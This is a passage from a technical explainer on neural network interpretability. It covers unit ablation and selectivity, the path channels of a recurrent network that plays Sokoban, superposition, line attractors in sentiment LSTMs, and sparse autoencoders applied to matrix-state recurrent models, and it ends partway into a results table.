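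A language model can also tolerate the loss of many units. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) reports that in most of its tests, setting about 400 units in one layer to zero did not raise the error rate. In some tests, ablating the lowest-ranked units first even worked better than ablating the highest-ranked first. Shifting the values of relatively few units, instead of zeroing them, caused more errors, and the highest-ranked units then consistently had the largest effect. This suggests that a missing signal may disrupt the network less than a misleading one.

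Ablating units in groups can show effects that single ablations miss, but ablating a large group does damage whichever units are in it. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the units in language models that responded most to grammar. Ablating the top 0.5% lowered performance on grammar tests by 5.34% on average, compared with 0.97% for the same number of random units. Ablating the top 5% lowered it by 15.17%, compared with 12.72% for random units. The comparison with random units shows that the larger ablation is weaker evidence for the importance of the selected units, even though it lowered performance more.

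### Whether selective units matter more

People tend to assume that a unit with a clear label is more important than one without. Morcos and colleagues tested this in image classifiers by giving each unit a selectivity score:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is its mean activation over all other classes. A score of 1 means the unit is active for only one class. In their convolutional networks, a unit was a whole channel, which holds one filter's values across the image.

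More selective units were not more important overall. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, with no clear relationship in the later ones. Morcos and colleagues found similar results when they replaced selectivity with a measure that also reflects information a unit carries about several classes.

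Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. They ablated a channel that responded to beds in a network that recognised 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. When one class out of 365 loses 23 percentage points, the average falls by 0.06 points, so a test of overall accuracy can easily miss a highly specialised channel. For more than half the channels in that network's last convolutional layer, ablation caused a drop of over 10% in at least one class.

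In this study too, selectivity predicted the overall damage poorly but predicted the largest drop in any one class well. Picking the largest of 365 drops will exaggerate any channel's effect, but the classes with the largest drops matched what the channels responded to, which chance wouldn't explain. Zhou and colleagues were right that the two sets of results are compatible, and I expect the same of a recurrent network's quotation unit. Removing it might barely change the average loss, yet ruin the network's ability to close quotations.

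Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, then tested whether networks need selective units by training image classifiers with a penalty or a reward for selectivity. One network became over 2% more accurate with less selectivity, and another lost only about 2% when its selectivity fell nearly to zero. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every case. A network can therefore do without selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. Selectivity may also help early in training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that suppressing it in the first rounds impaired learning.

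All of this evidence comes from image classifiers without recurrence. The selectivity score doesn't carry over to tanh units, because its denominator would be zero for a unit that averages 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the others.

For LSTMs, some of the best evidence comes from several translation networks that Bau and colleagues trained separately, each with 500 units per layer. They ranked each unit by its highest correlation with any unit in another network, on the theory that useful units should appear in more than one network. In an English–Spanish network, setting the top 50 units to zero lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality out of 100, by 15 to 20 points, compared with only 2 or 3 points for the bottom 50.

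Many of the top units tracked a word's position in the sentence. Units that tracked parentheses also ranked highly, and the best one was in the top 40 in 13 of 15 networks. The group of units that the translation depends on therefore includes some with clear labels, but removing 50 units together doesn't show how much each one matters.

Bau and colleagues also changed the values of single units to see whether the translation changed as expected. Altering one tense unit turned past tense into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. Number and gender were harder to change, with success rates of 37% and 21% even when they altered five units. But some of their examples used values such as −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, and an LSTM's hidden values stay between −1 and 1. These examples show that the unit can affect the verb's tense, but not that its normal values are large enough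 to determine it. The result for a unit for grammatical number is more convincing, because a value of 0.125 was enough to make "the interested parties" singular in Spanish.

In other recurrent networks, a unit's label is less closely connected to its importance. *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) studied a network with 50 hidden units that had to tell stimuli apart by their timing. No single ablation did much damage, and the two units whose removal did the most were not in the time cell sequence. *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex* describes recurrent networks fitted to recordings from mice, in which separate groups of units coded for a taste or for the animal's choice. Setting any one group to zero weakened both the taste and choice signals.

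Recent work on language models mostly finds that selective units matter more than others, though often not by much. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), ablating units that distinguished between the senses of a word changed the predictions of smaller models three to five times as much as ablating comparable units. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1, and the absolute effects were tiny. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) found that removing units selective for the doer of an action improved a larger model's score for that role by 14.4%, but the researchers trained the model further after the removal, which gave it a chance to reorganise.

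None of these studies ranked the units of a single hidden state by magnitude and then ablated the largest ones, which would be the most direct test of whether magnitude indicates salience. Setting units to zero would bias this test, because zeroing a unit at 0.90 moves the state 18 times as far as zeroing one at 0.05. Zeroing the largest units would therefore tend to do the most damage even if their size were unrelated to how the network uses them. Replacing each unit's value with its value from another input would be fairer, because a unit that is always near 0.88 would then hardly change. If replacing the largest units still did the most damage, that would be good evidence that magnitude is related to salience in that network.

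## Comparing rival moves in a network that plays Sokoban

A difference in activation between two units in one hidden state may reflect only their scales. But if the network's weights make the two units compete, which one is larger affects the network's computation. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a case like this in a recurrent network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Units for different directions of movement suppress each other until only one has a large value, and that unit indicates which way the network will push a box.

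### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and has to push every box onto a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull any, so a box in a corner is stuck for good. The network trained on levels with four boxes and four targets, on a 10 × 10 grid with walls around the edge. It learned only from rewards, gaining 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and losing 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

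The network follows a 2019 design by Guez and colleagues. It has three LSTM layers with 32 channels each, and every channel is a grid with one value for each square of the level, which makes 96 values per square and 9,600 units in total. The layers are convolutional, so a channel uses the same weights at every square and draws mainly on values from neighbouring squares. All three layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The output gate in this version ranges from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so it can reverse a value's sign, but the hidden values still lie between −1 and 1.

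### Path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and labelled 75 of them. They call the ones that store future moves path channels. Each path channel covers one direction of movement, for either boxes or the agent, the character that the network controls. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the network plans to push a box right from that square, possibly dozens of moves later.

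Twenty channels each track box moves in a single direction, and ten each track agent moves in a single direction. Another 29 mix plan information from several directions, so a high value in one of them does not identify a single move. The remaining labelled channels mostly mark targets or hold the agent's next action.

To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues used linear regression to predict each channel's values. For the box channels, predictions based only on the current board had an average correlation of 0.21 with the real values. Adding the moves the network later made raised this to 0.66. For the agent channels, the correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.51. The channels therefore contain information about future moves, but a correlation of 0.66 accounts for less than half of a channel's variation. Taufeeque and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because a feature that is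 either 0 or 1 can't capture a plan that builds up gradually.

Reading a move from these channels requires correcting for sign and position. Some channels, including one of the main ones for downward pushes, mark a planned move with a large negative value. Many channels also store a square's value one or two squares away from that square. Comparing raw values at one grid position could therefore mean comparing plans for different squares, with some of the signs reversed.

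### Two equally good routes

The network builds a plan from both ends. Some weights detect boxes and targets a few squares away and give high values to the squares in line with them. Others, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, lengthen these chains of high values one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the chains meet, they form a complete path.

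Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which the network could push a box along two equally good routes, down and then right or right and then down. At first, both routes had similar values. The weights between the "down" and "right" channels are negative, so a high value for one direction lowers the other at the same square. Within the first two steps, the slightly stronger route switched the other one off, which is known as a winner-takes-all mechanism.

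A simplified calculation shows why a small lead is enough. Let $a$ and $b$ be the values for "down" and "right" at the box's square. At each tick, each value keeps a share $p$ of itself and loses $q$ times its rival:

$$a' = pa - qb, \qquad b' = pb - qa$$

Subtracting and adding these equations, then dividing one result by the other, gives

$$\frac{a'-b'}{a'+b'} = \frac{p+q}{p-q}\cdot\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

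The lead, as a share of the total, therefore grows by the same factor at every tick. In the trained network, the average weight is about 0.5 between box channels for the same direction and about −0.2 between box channels for different directions. With $p=0.5$ and $q=0.2$, the factor is 2.33. If "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, their ratio rises from 1.08 to 1.21, 1.56 and then 3.07 over three ticks, and "right" becomes negative on the fourth. Both values shrink in this calculation because it leaves out the gates and inputs that keep the winner high in the trained network.

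If $q$ is zero, the ratio stays at 1.08 and neither direction becomes dominant. Similarly, when Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. In the conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the altered network as unable to select a plan.

This is good evidence that the relative size of two values in one state can determine what the network does. However, the demonstration uses a single level made for the purpose, so it shows how the network chooses but not how often it ends up choosing the direction with the larger value at the first step in ordinary levels, where the early values may be incomplete.

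### Clearing and editing the channels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the network relies on its path channels by clearing the stored values of different groups of channels and measuring the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels. Clearing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, and clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, they also cleared 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times as much as clearing the other 37.

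The test measures only what the network needs to remember, which isn't everything it uses. Judging by the channel counts, the 37 other channels include eight that hold the agent's next action. The network computes this action from its path channels, so it can presumably recompute it after the stored result is cleared. Clearing these eight channels may therefore do little damage even though the network depends on them for every move.

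Editing the channels gives a more direct test. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the values to represent a different move and counted how often the network's behaviour changed to match:

| Edited values | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, pooled over the grid | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, square by square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
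| Agent path channels only | 53.2% |

The near-perfect results for the next-action channels are unsurprising, because these channels are the last stage before the output. The network extracts the move planned for the agent's current square and spreads that value across a whole channel, which the final layers use to determine the action. The largest of the four pooled values therefore indicates the next move very reliably, but contains no information about the rest of the plan.

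The 86.3% for the box channels matters more, because these channels represent moves that may be many steps away. Adding the agent channels raises the success rate by less than two points. The agent channels alone probably do worse because they copy much of their content from the box channels. When the agent is about to push a box, an edit to the agent channels conflicts with the unchanged plan for the box. A large value in an agent channel may therefore predict well where the agent will go without being the main cause.

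### What probes had already found

Earlier studies used probes to read plans from similar networks. A probe is a separate classifier trained to predict a feature from the network's values. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network with the same layers, channels and ticks but different inputs and much less training. For each square, one probe took the 32 values of one layer's cell state and predicted whether a box would leave that square moving up, down, left or right, or not at all. Another probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square.

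Both probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. Giving the probes the values from the surrounding 3 × 3 patch barely helped, which suggests that the network stores the plan for a square mostly at that square. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions improved over the 15 extra ticks, as expected if the network was still computing its plan.

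Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, used the same kind of probe on related Sokoban networks that run through their layers only once per step. At first, a network with four layers had a more complete plan than one with two, but the smaller network caught up within a few steps and played almost as well. A low value early in a level may therefore mean only that the network hasn't planned that far yet.

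A probe weighs many values together, so it can work even if no single unit means anything on its own. The labels in *Path Channels* make a stronger claim, that individual channels stand for particular moves. Taufeeque and colleagues compared their edits with those from probes in an earlier study of theirs, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. The 2024 study changed the hidden and cell values $h$ at a square by the smallest amount that would raise the probe's score for a chosen move to a set level $\alpha$:

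$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)$$

Here $p$ contains the probe's weights for that move. If the score was already above $\alpha$, nothing changed. The edit also set the scores for the other directions to zero. Setting $\alpha$ too low had no effect, and setting it too high made the agent act randomly.

These edits succeeded 82.5% of the time for the box probe, compared with 86.3% for the box channels. That difference is small, and the margins of error overlap. The difference is much clearer for the agent, where the probe edits succeeded 20.7% of the time and the channel edits 53.2%.

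The probe figures are also best-case scores. For each move, the 2024 study tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting a box stuck in an obvious way. Even so, the average success rates were only 49.3% for the box probe and 7.1% for the agent probe. Some allowance is reasonable, since a network that avoids pushing a box into a dead end is playing well. But the comparison is fair only if the channel edits had the same allowance.

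Bush and colleagues reported very different results for their agent probe. They added its weights directly to the cell state in levels built with a short route and a long one, and counted a success when the network solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, this succeeded in 90.1% to 98.8% of cases for the agent's route and 56.2% to 80.6% for a box's route. Random vectors of about the same length succeeded in 4% to 34% of cases on average.

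The two sets of figures don't necessarily conflict. In Bush and colleagues' levels for the agent probe, the agent had to choose a path to the part of the board with the boxes, so the plan for the boxes didn't interfere. Bush and colleagues also edited several squares and kept most of the edits in place at every step. The 2024 study used difficult ordinary levels and edited only the current square, and it suggests that contradictory values on the other squares may have interfered.

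The 2024 study also missed the competition between routes. Its probes showed the network's plan for a box changing, but the study found no evidence of several plans at once and no mechanism for choosing between them. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and select the best. The later work on path channels found both simultaneous plans and a mechanism for choosing between them. One likely reason for the difference is that a probe that gives a single answer for each square doesn't show the second-ranked direction, while the channels have separate values for each direction.

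### Where the largest value misleads

Even in this network, the largest value at a square can be a poor guide to what will happen there, partly because path channels cover different time spans. Short-term channels store moves up to about 10 steps away, and long-term channels store moves about 10 to 50 steps away. If the network plans to push one box right from a square now and another box down from the same square later, a short-term "right" channel and a long-term "down" channel will both be high there. These channels aren't rivals, because both moves will happen.

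The winner-takes-all mechanism operates only among the short-term channels, so the later move's long-term channel can hold its value without interference. Until the agent moves right, the short-term "right" channel inhibits the short-term "down" channel. After that move, the inhibition ends and the value for the later move passes from the long-term channel to the short-term one. The short-term "down" value therefore jumps even though the plan hasn't changed.

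A lead can also come from a built-in preference. The weights that extend a path in a straight line are larger than those that make it turn, so going straight usually starts with a higher value. In one 20 × 20 level, the chain growing backwards from a target reached a square where it could continue straight or turn. The value for continuing was much higher, but that route ran into a wall. The network then abandoned it and found the correct path through the turn. Comparing the two values at the junction would have correctly predicted the route the network tried first, but not the one it finally took.

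A negative value made the network turn back. In its path channels, the network puts strongly negative values on obstacles, and the extension kernels spread these values back along the path. This weakens the failed route until an alternative can replace it. Sorting by absolute size would rank such an obstacle near the top, wrongly suggesting a strong plan to push a box through it.

When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at that wall positive, the network planned a path through it. They repeated the edit in 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had lost more than half its value in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. The edit prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. They explain that the figure is lower for short-term channels because these also turn negative for other reasons, such as losing to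 a rival direction. A negative value can therefore mean that a move is impossible or only that another move is ahead. In the channels with reversed signs, it can mean that the move is part of the plan.

A higher value also doesn't mean a shorter path. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network a level with two nearly finished routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When each had two squares left to fill in, both reached the target, but the longer route arrived with the higher value and won. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, the shorter one won. In ordinary levels, a short path usually wins because the network finishes building it first. The rewards penalized every step, but the values in the path channels do not include that penalty.

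Values also fade as a path gets longer. On a 40 × 40 version of the level with the wall, the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares, and the network failed. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 kept the values high enough for the network to solve the level. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and values elsewhere changed chaotically. A low value far from both the box and the target may therefore reflect distance more than uncertainty about the move.

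Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find a clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels and considered them not very useful. But a regression on the board and future moves predicted those channels with an average correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.16 for the board alone, so these channels may also hold some of the plan. The researchers also can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

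### Why this network is easier to read

Magnitudes are more informative here than in most recurrent networks for several reasons. The values are arranged as a map of the board, so researchers know which square each one refers to once the offsets are corrected. Each channel uses the same weights everywhere, so its values at different squares can reasonably be compared. Researchers can check every label against the actual moves. The network has about 1.3 million parameters, which is small enough for them to examine its weights directly.

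The network also relies little on slow accumulation in its cell state. Replacing the cell state with its mean at the start of every step lowered performance by 21%, and doing the same to the forget gate lowered it by less than 3%. When the hidden state or any other gate was replaced with its mean, the network could not solve any levels. The plan therefore passes from step to step mainly through the hidden state, and differences in how long individual cells retain information distort the hidden state's values much less than they would in a typical language model.

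The most important reason is that directions inhibit each other. The short-term values for "down" and "right" at the same square compete directly, unlike the quotation and indentation units of a language model, so their relative size matters. This argument doesn't apply to comparisons between a path channel and a channel that marks targets, even at the same square.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the same structure in four more networks, trained from different random starting points. An automatic method found 28 to 36 channels for box and agent moves in each, including short-term and long-term ones. All four networks had similar plan extension kernels, and most had clear inhibition between directions. The automatic labels are less reliable than the manual ones, with an F1 score of 73.7% for finding box and agent channels in the original network. The researchers compared only the channels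 and weights in the new networks, and did not repeat the edits that had shown their effect on behaviour. All five networks have the same design and play the same game, and Taufeeque and colleagues caution that a transformer or an ordinary LSTM might learn a different method.

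## Features spread across many units

The Sokoban network keeps a separate value for each direction of movement, so one large value can stand for one move. Many recurrent networks have no such arrangement. They represent a feature along a direction with weights $d_i$, and the feature's strength is the projection of the hidden state onto that direction:

$$s_t = \sum_i d_i\, h_{t,i}, \qquad \sum_i d_i^2 = 1$$

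Suppose a direction gives 100 units a weight of 0.1 each, and each unit has an activation of 0.1. The projection is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so a readout with these weights receives as much as it could from a single unit with a weight of 1 at its maximum activation. But sorting the state by magnitude would rank all 100 units below an unrelated unit at 0.2, and LSTMVis with a threshold of 0.3 would select none of them.

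Following one unit over time, usually the safer comparison, doesn't help much here either. If other influences move each unit independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the feature's effect on any one unit is no larger than that unit's ordinary variation. When the units are projected onto the feature's direction, these variations mostly cancel, leaving a standard deviation of 0.1, so the feature's effect there is ten standard deviations. Ablating a single unit would lower the projection by only 1%.

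### More features than units

A state with $n$ units has at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more than $n$ features by using directions that overlap. Elhage and collaborators developed the idea in 2022 with small artificial networks. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), superposition works only if few features are active at once and the network tolerates small errors.

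Two units are enough to show the effect. Let a quotation add (0.8, 0.6) to the state, a comment (0.8, −0.6) and a web address (−1, 0). Projecting the state onto each of these directions gives a score for each feature:

| Present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Quotation score | Comment score | Web address score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.28 | −0.8 |
| Comment | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.28 | 1 | −0.8 |
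| Web address | −1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Quotation and web address | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.52 | 0.2 |

Unit 1 has the largest value, 0.8, in both a quotation and a comment, so that value alone isn't enough to distinguish them. A network that ignores scores of 0.28 or less still identifies each feature correctly when it occurs alone. When a quotation contains a web address, both features present score only 0.2, so the network misses them. Unit 1 also falls to −0.2, although each of the two features moves it by at least 0.8.

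Rare features are well suited to sharing units because they are seldom active at the same time. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, frequent features may need directions that overlap less with those of other features. A unit that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. The book gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats and pieces of program code.

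In a recurrent network, features also overlap with their own past. If the recurrence is linear and starts from zero, the hidden state is

$$h_t = \sum_{s \ge 0} \sum_i f_{i,t-s}\, w_i^{(s)}$$

where $f_{i,t-s}$ is the value of feature $i$ at $s$ steps ago and $w_i^{(s)}$ is its input direction after $s$ applications of the recurrence. The same feature can therefore point in one direction when it is new and in another five steps later. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes 2026 work by Sharma and colleagues on networks that had to output whatever they received $\tau$ steps earlier. Part of the error comes from single inputs of the wrong age and grows in proportion to $p$, the chance that an input is active. Another part comes from pairs of inputs of different ages and grows with $p^2$. Making inputs rarer therefore reduces the interference from pairs fastest, but a single old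 input can still disturb the readout. Networks with a ReLU in the recurrence can also suppress old states.

### Sentiment as a position on a line

A feature spread over many units can still have a simple form. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained four kinds of recurrent network on three datasets to classify reviews as positive or negative. Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. The LSTM's individual units looked "inscrutable" at a glance when plotted over the first 150 tokens of a review.

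They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which states vary most. Across 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the hidden state. States in an untrained network varied along many more directions.

Next, they looked for fixed points, which are states that barely change when the network receives no input. If $F$ is the update rule and $N$ is the number of units, a fixed point makes this quantity close to zero:

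$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

A search from many starting states found about 500 points with $q$ below $10^{-8}$. The points lay along a curve whose main direction lined up with the readout weights. Together they form a line attractor. Without input, the state settles near the line within a few steps and then hardly moves. "Amazing" pushes it towards one end and "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words have little effect. The position along the line is in effect a running total of the positive and negative words so far.

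To find out how long the total lasts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues approximated the network near each fixed point by a linear one. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of this approximation corresponds to a pattern of activity that decays by a factor of $e$ every $|1/\ln|\lambda||$ steps. The slowest pattern took about 1,000 tokens to decay by this factor, and the next two took about 100. By the end of an average Yelp review, which has about 175 words, the slowest pattern retains 84% of what the first word contributed and the next two retain 17%.

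If the line were perfectly straight, the value of unit $i$ at position $\theta$ would be

$$h_i = c_i + \theta\, m_i$$

where $c$ is the neutral state and $m$ is the direction of the line. A unit with $c_i = 0.7$ and $m_i = 0.02$ would be near the top of a sorted list for every review. A unit with $c_i = 0$ and $m_i = 0.1$ follows sentiment five times as strongly but only reaches 0.3 at $\theta = 3$. Sorting one state by magnitude would therefore largely reveal $c$, which is the same for all reviews. Subtracting $c$ and projecting the rest onto $m$ would recover the sentiment.

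A sentiment unit like the one Radford and colleagues found could be a special case in which $m$ points mostly along one unit. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not measure how evenly $m$ was spread over the units, so a few units may have carried much of it. They have strong evidence that sentiment follows a line, but an inscrutable plot is weak evidence that no unit tracks sentiment.

The linear approximation was off by only about 10% at each step, but the errors accumulated, and a classifier based on it did much worse than the LSTM. A running total ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network handles "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected a further mechanism because the gated networks did a few points better than a classifier that ignores word order. In their results, this advantage was about two points on Yelp and at most half a point on short film reviews. On IMDB,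 the simpler classifier beat all four networks. Adding up words may therefore explain most of what the networks do.

The shape of the hidden states varies with the task. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) studied recurrent networks that identify what a user wants, such as adding a song to a playlist. With balanced training data, the hidden state moved towards a separate outer region for each kind of request, and those regions aligned with the readout weights. With unbalanced data, the clusters for rare requests were less distinct. The network's answer in this task depends on which region the whole state has reached.

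Some units can still matter more than others when the whole state follows an orderly pattern. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks to turn random noise into outputs that switch unpredictably between a few modes. The hidden state circled along closed orbits, lingering in one region for each kind of output. But a small set of units, which someone looking only at the orbits would miss, started the moves between regions. The researchers called these units kick neurons and confirmed their role by intervening on the network.

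### Levels of reasoning in a small LSTM

Stepanik (2023), in *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k thinking*, found a more abstract feature that no single unit obviously tracked. One hundred people had played Rock-Paper-Scissors against a bot they believed was human. The bot used one level of reasoning in each block of 40 rounds, apart from occasional random moves. At level 0, it chose moves with fixed probabilities. At level 1, it played the best response to a level-0 player, and at level 2, the best response to a level-1 player.

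Stepanik trained an LSTM with 50 units to predict the bot's next move from eight rounds of play. It correctly predicted 92% of the non-random moves in the test data, compared with 33% for guessing. Plots of the 50 activations showed no obvious order that matched the strategic variables. But classifiers that received all 50 activations could identify the bot's level within a few rounds and were correct in over 99% of test cases. When Stepanik joined two blocks so that the level changed halfway, the classifiers identified the new level after a short period of uncertainty.

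This is good evidence that the hidden state contains enough information to work out the level, but weaker evidence that the network represents the level itself. Each classifier had its own hidden layer, so it could have worked out the level from activations that only recorded recent moves. The level follows fairly directly from the moves, and a separate Bayesian model could infer it from them. Giving the same classifiers the moves instead would have shown how much the LSTM contributed. Stepanik also points out that the network may distinguish several unrelated strategies without ordering them as levels.

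The only evidence that the level is spread over units comes from looking at plots. Correlating each of the 50 units with each of the three levels would have taken 150 calculations and could have revealed a unit that the plots did not.

### Ranking learned features instead of units

If features don't match units, a researcher can learn a new list of features and rank those instead. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a small number of features. For an activation vector $x$, it computes

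$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\ e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The first formula, the encoder, gives each feature a coefficient $f_i$. The second, the decoder, adds up the feature directions $d_i$ in proportion to their coefficients. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most coefficients to zero.

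Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three such autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a transformer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Some features responded to a subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

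The two-unit example shows how the method separates overlapping features. If the encoder uses the three directions as its weights, with a bias of −0.28 for each feature, then for the state (0.8, 0.6) the quotation feature gets a coefficient of 0.72 and the other two get zero. A decoder direction of length 1/0.72 restores the state exactly.

The coefficient of 0.72 has no fixed meaning, because halving $f_i$ and doubling $d_i$ would give the same reconstruction. ReLU units can be rescaled in the same way. Templeton and colleagues remove this ambiguity by multiplying the coefficient by the length of $d_i$, which gives 1 in this example. The product is the length of the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction, and it allows a fairer comparison between features. But it isn't always proportional to the feature's strength. A quotation at half strength, (0.4, 0.3), has a coefficient of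 0.5 − 0.28 = 0.22, which becomes 0.31 after the multiplication. Any quotation at a strength of 0.28 or less gets zero.

Sparse autoencoders also reduce two problems with sorting units. A unit that stays near 0.88 for every input mostly adds to the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$, so it doesn't need to appear in the list of active features. Coefficients are never negative, so opposite features usually need separate entries.

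### States that are matrices

Some recent recurrent language models carry a matrix from step to step instead of a vector. In each layer, one or more heads compute a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$ and a query $q_t$ from the current token. The key works like an address, the value is what the head stores there, and the query retrieves it later. In the notation of *OSDN* (2026), three of these models update their state matrix $S_t$ as follows:

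| Model | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | $\gamma_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ | $S_t q_t$ |
| DeltaNet | $S_{t-1} + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top - \beta_t S_{t-1} k_t k_t^\top$ | $S_t q_t$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top - \alpha_t \beta_t S_{t-1} k_t k_t^\top$ | $S_t q_t$ |

The term $v_t k_t^\top$ is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$th number of the value times the $j$th number of the key. It has rank 1, meaning its rows are all multiples of a single row. The factors $\gamma_t$ and $\alpha_t$ control how much of the old state remains, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the new write. RWKV-7, another model of this type, combines writing with erasing in an update of rank 2.

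*SPARE* (2026) writes the Gated DeltaNet rule in a form that is easier to interpret:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1} k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

Here $S_{t-1}k_t$ is the value already stored under the current key, so the model writes only the difference between the new value and what remains of the old one. If a head writes the same value three times under the same key of length 1, with no decay and $\beta_t = 1$, Mamba-2 stores three times the value, while Gated DeltaNet stores it once. A large stored value in Mamba-2 can therefore reflect repetition that wouldn't increase the stored value in Gated DeltaNet.

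These states are also much bigger than those of older networks, and ranking their individual entries by magnitude makes little sense. The models in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) have 16 heads per layer with a 128 × 128 matrix each, or 262,144 numbers per layer. A write can affect every number in its matrix. If the key and the value each have length 1 and are spread evenly over 128 coordinates, the write changes each of the 16,384 entries by only 0.0078, yet a query equal to the key recovers the whole value. The update is also linear in the old state, so a change of basis can rearrange the entries much as it does in the linear networks above.

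### Replacing one memory update

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026), a May preprint, gives each sparse autoencoder feature the form of a single write. Each feature, called an atom, is an outer product $u_i w_i^\top$, where $u_i$ acts as a value and $w_i$ as a key. An atom can directly replace one of the model's own writes, and for a 128 × 128 matrix it takes 256 numbers to specify. A standard sparse autoencoder could treat the matrix as a list of numbers, but each feature would then take 16,384 numbers to specify and might mix many writes.

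Young trained the autoencoders on Gated DeltaNet states produced while Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model that combines recurrent and attention layers, processed 5,000 web passages. Each autoencoder covered one head and had 2,048 atoms. It rebuilt each state from the 32 atoms with the largest coefficients. In the head Young studied most, only 316 atoms were active on held-out text. One responded to delimiters next to the numbers in lists, and another to parts of names that had just appeared for the first time.

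The replacement test goes as follows:

1. Find a position where at least one atom is active, and choose the atom with the largest coefficient.
2. Remove the model's own write at that position, and insert the atom multiplied by its coefficient.
3. Run the rest of the model and measure how far its predictions move from the original ones.
4. Repeat with the write deleted, and again with a random atom that has the same coefficient.

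The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predictions don't change. The medians for one head in each of three layers were:

| Layer | Positions | Learned atom | Deletion | Random atom | Atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
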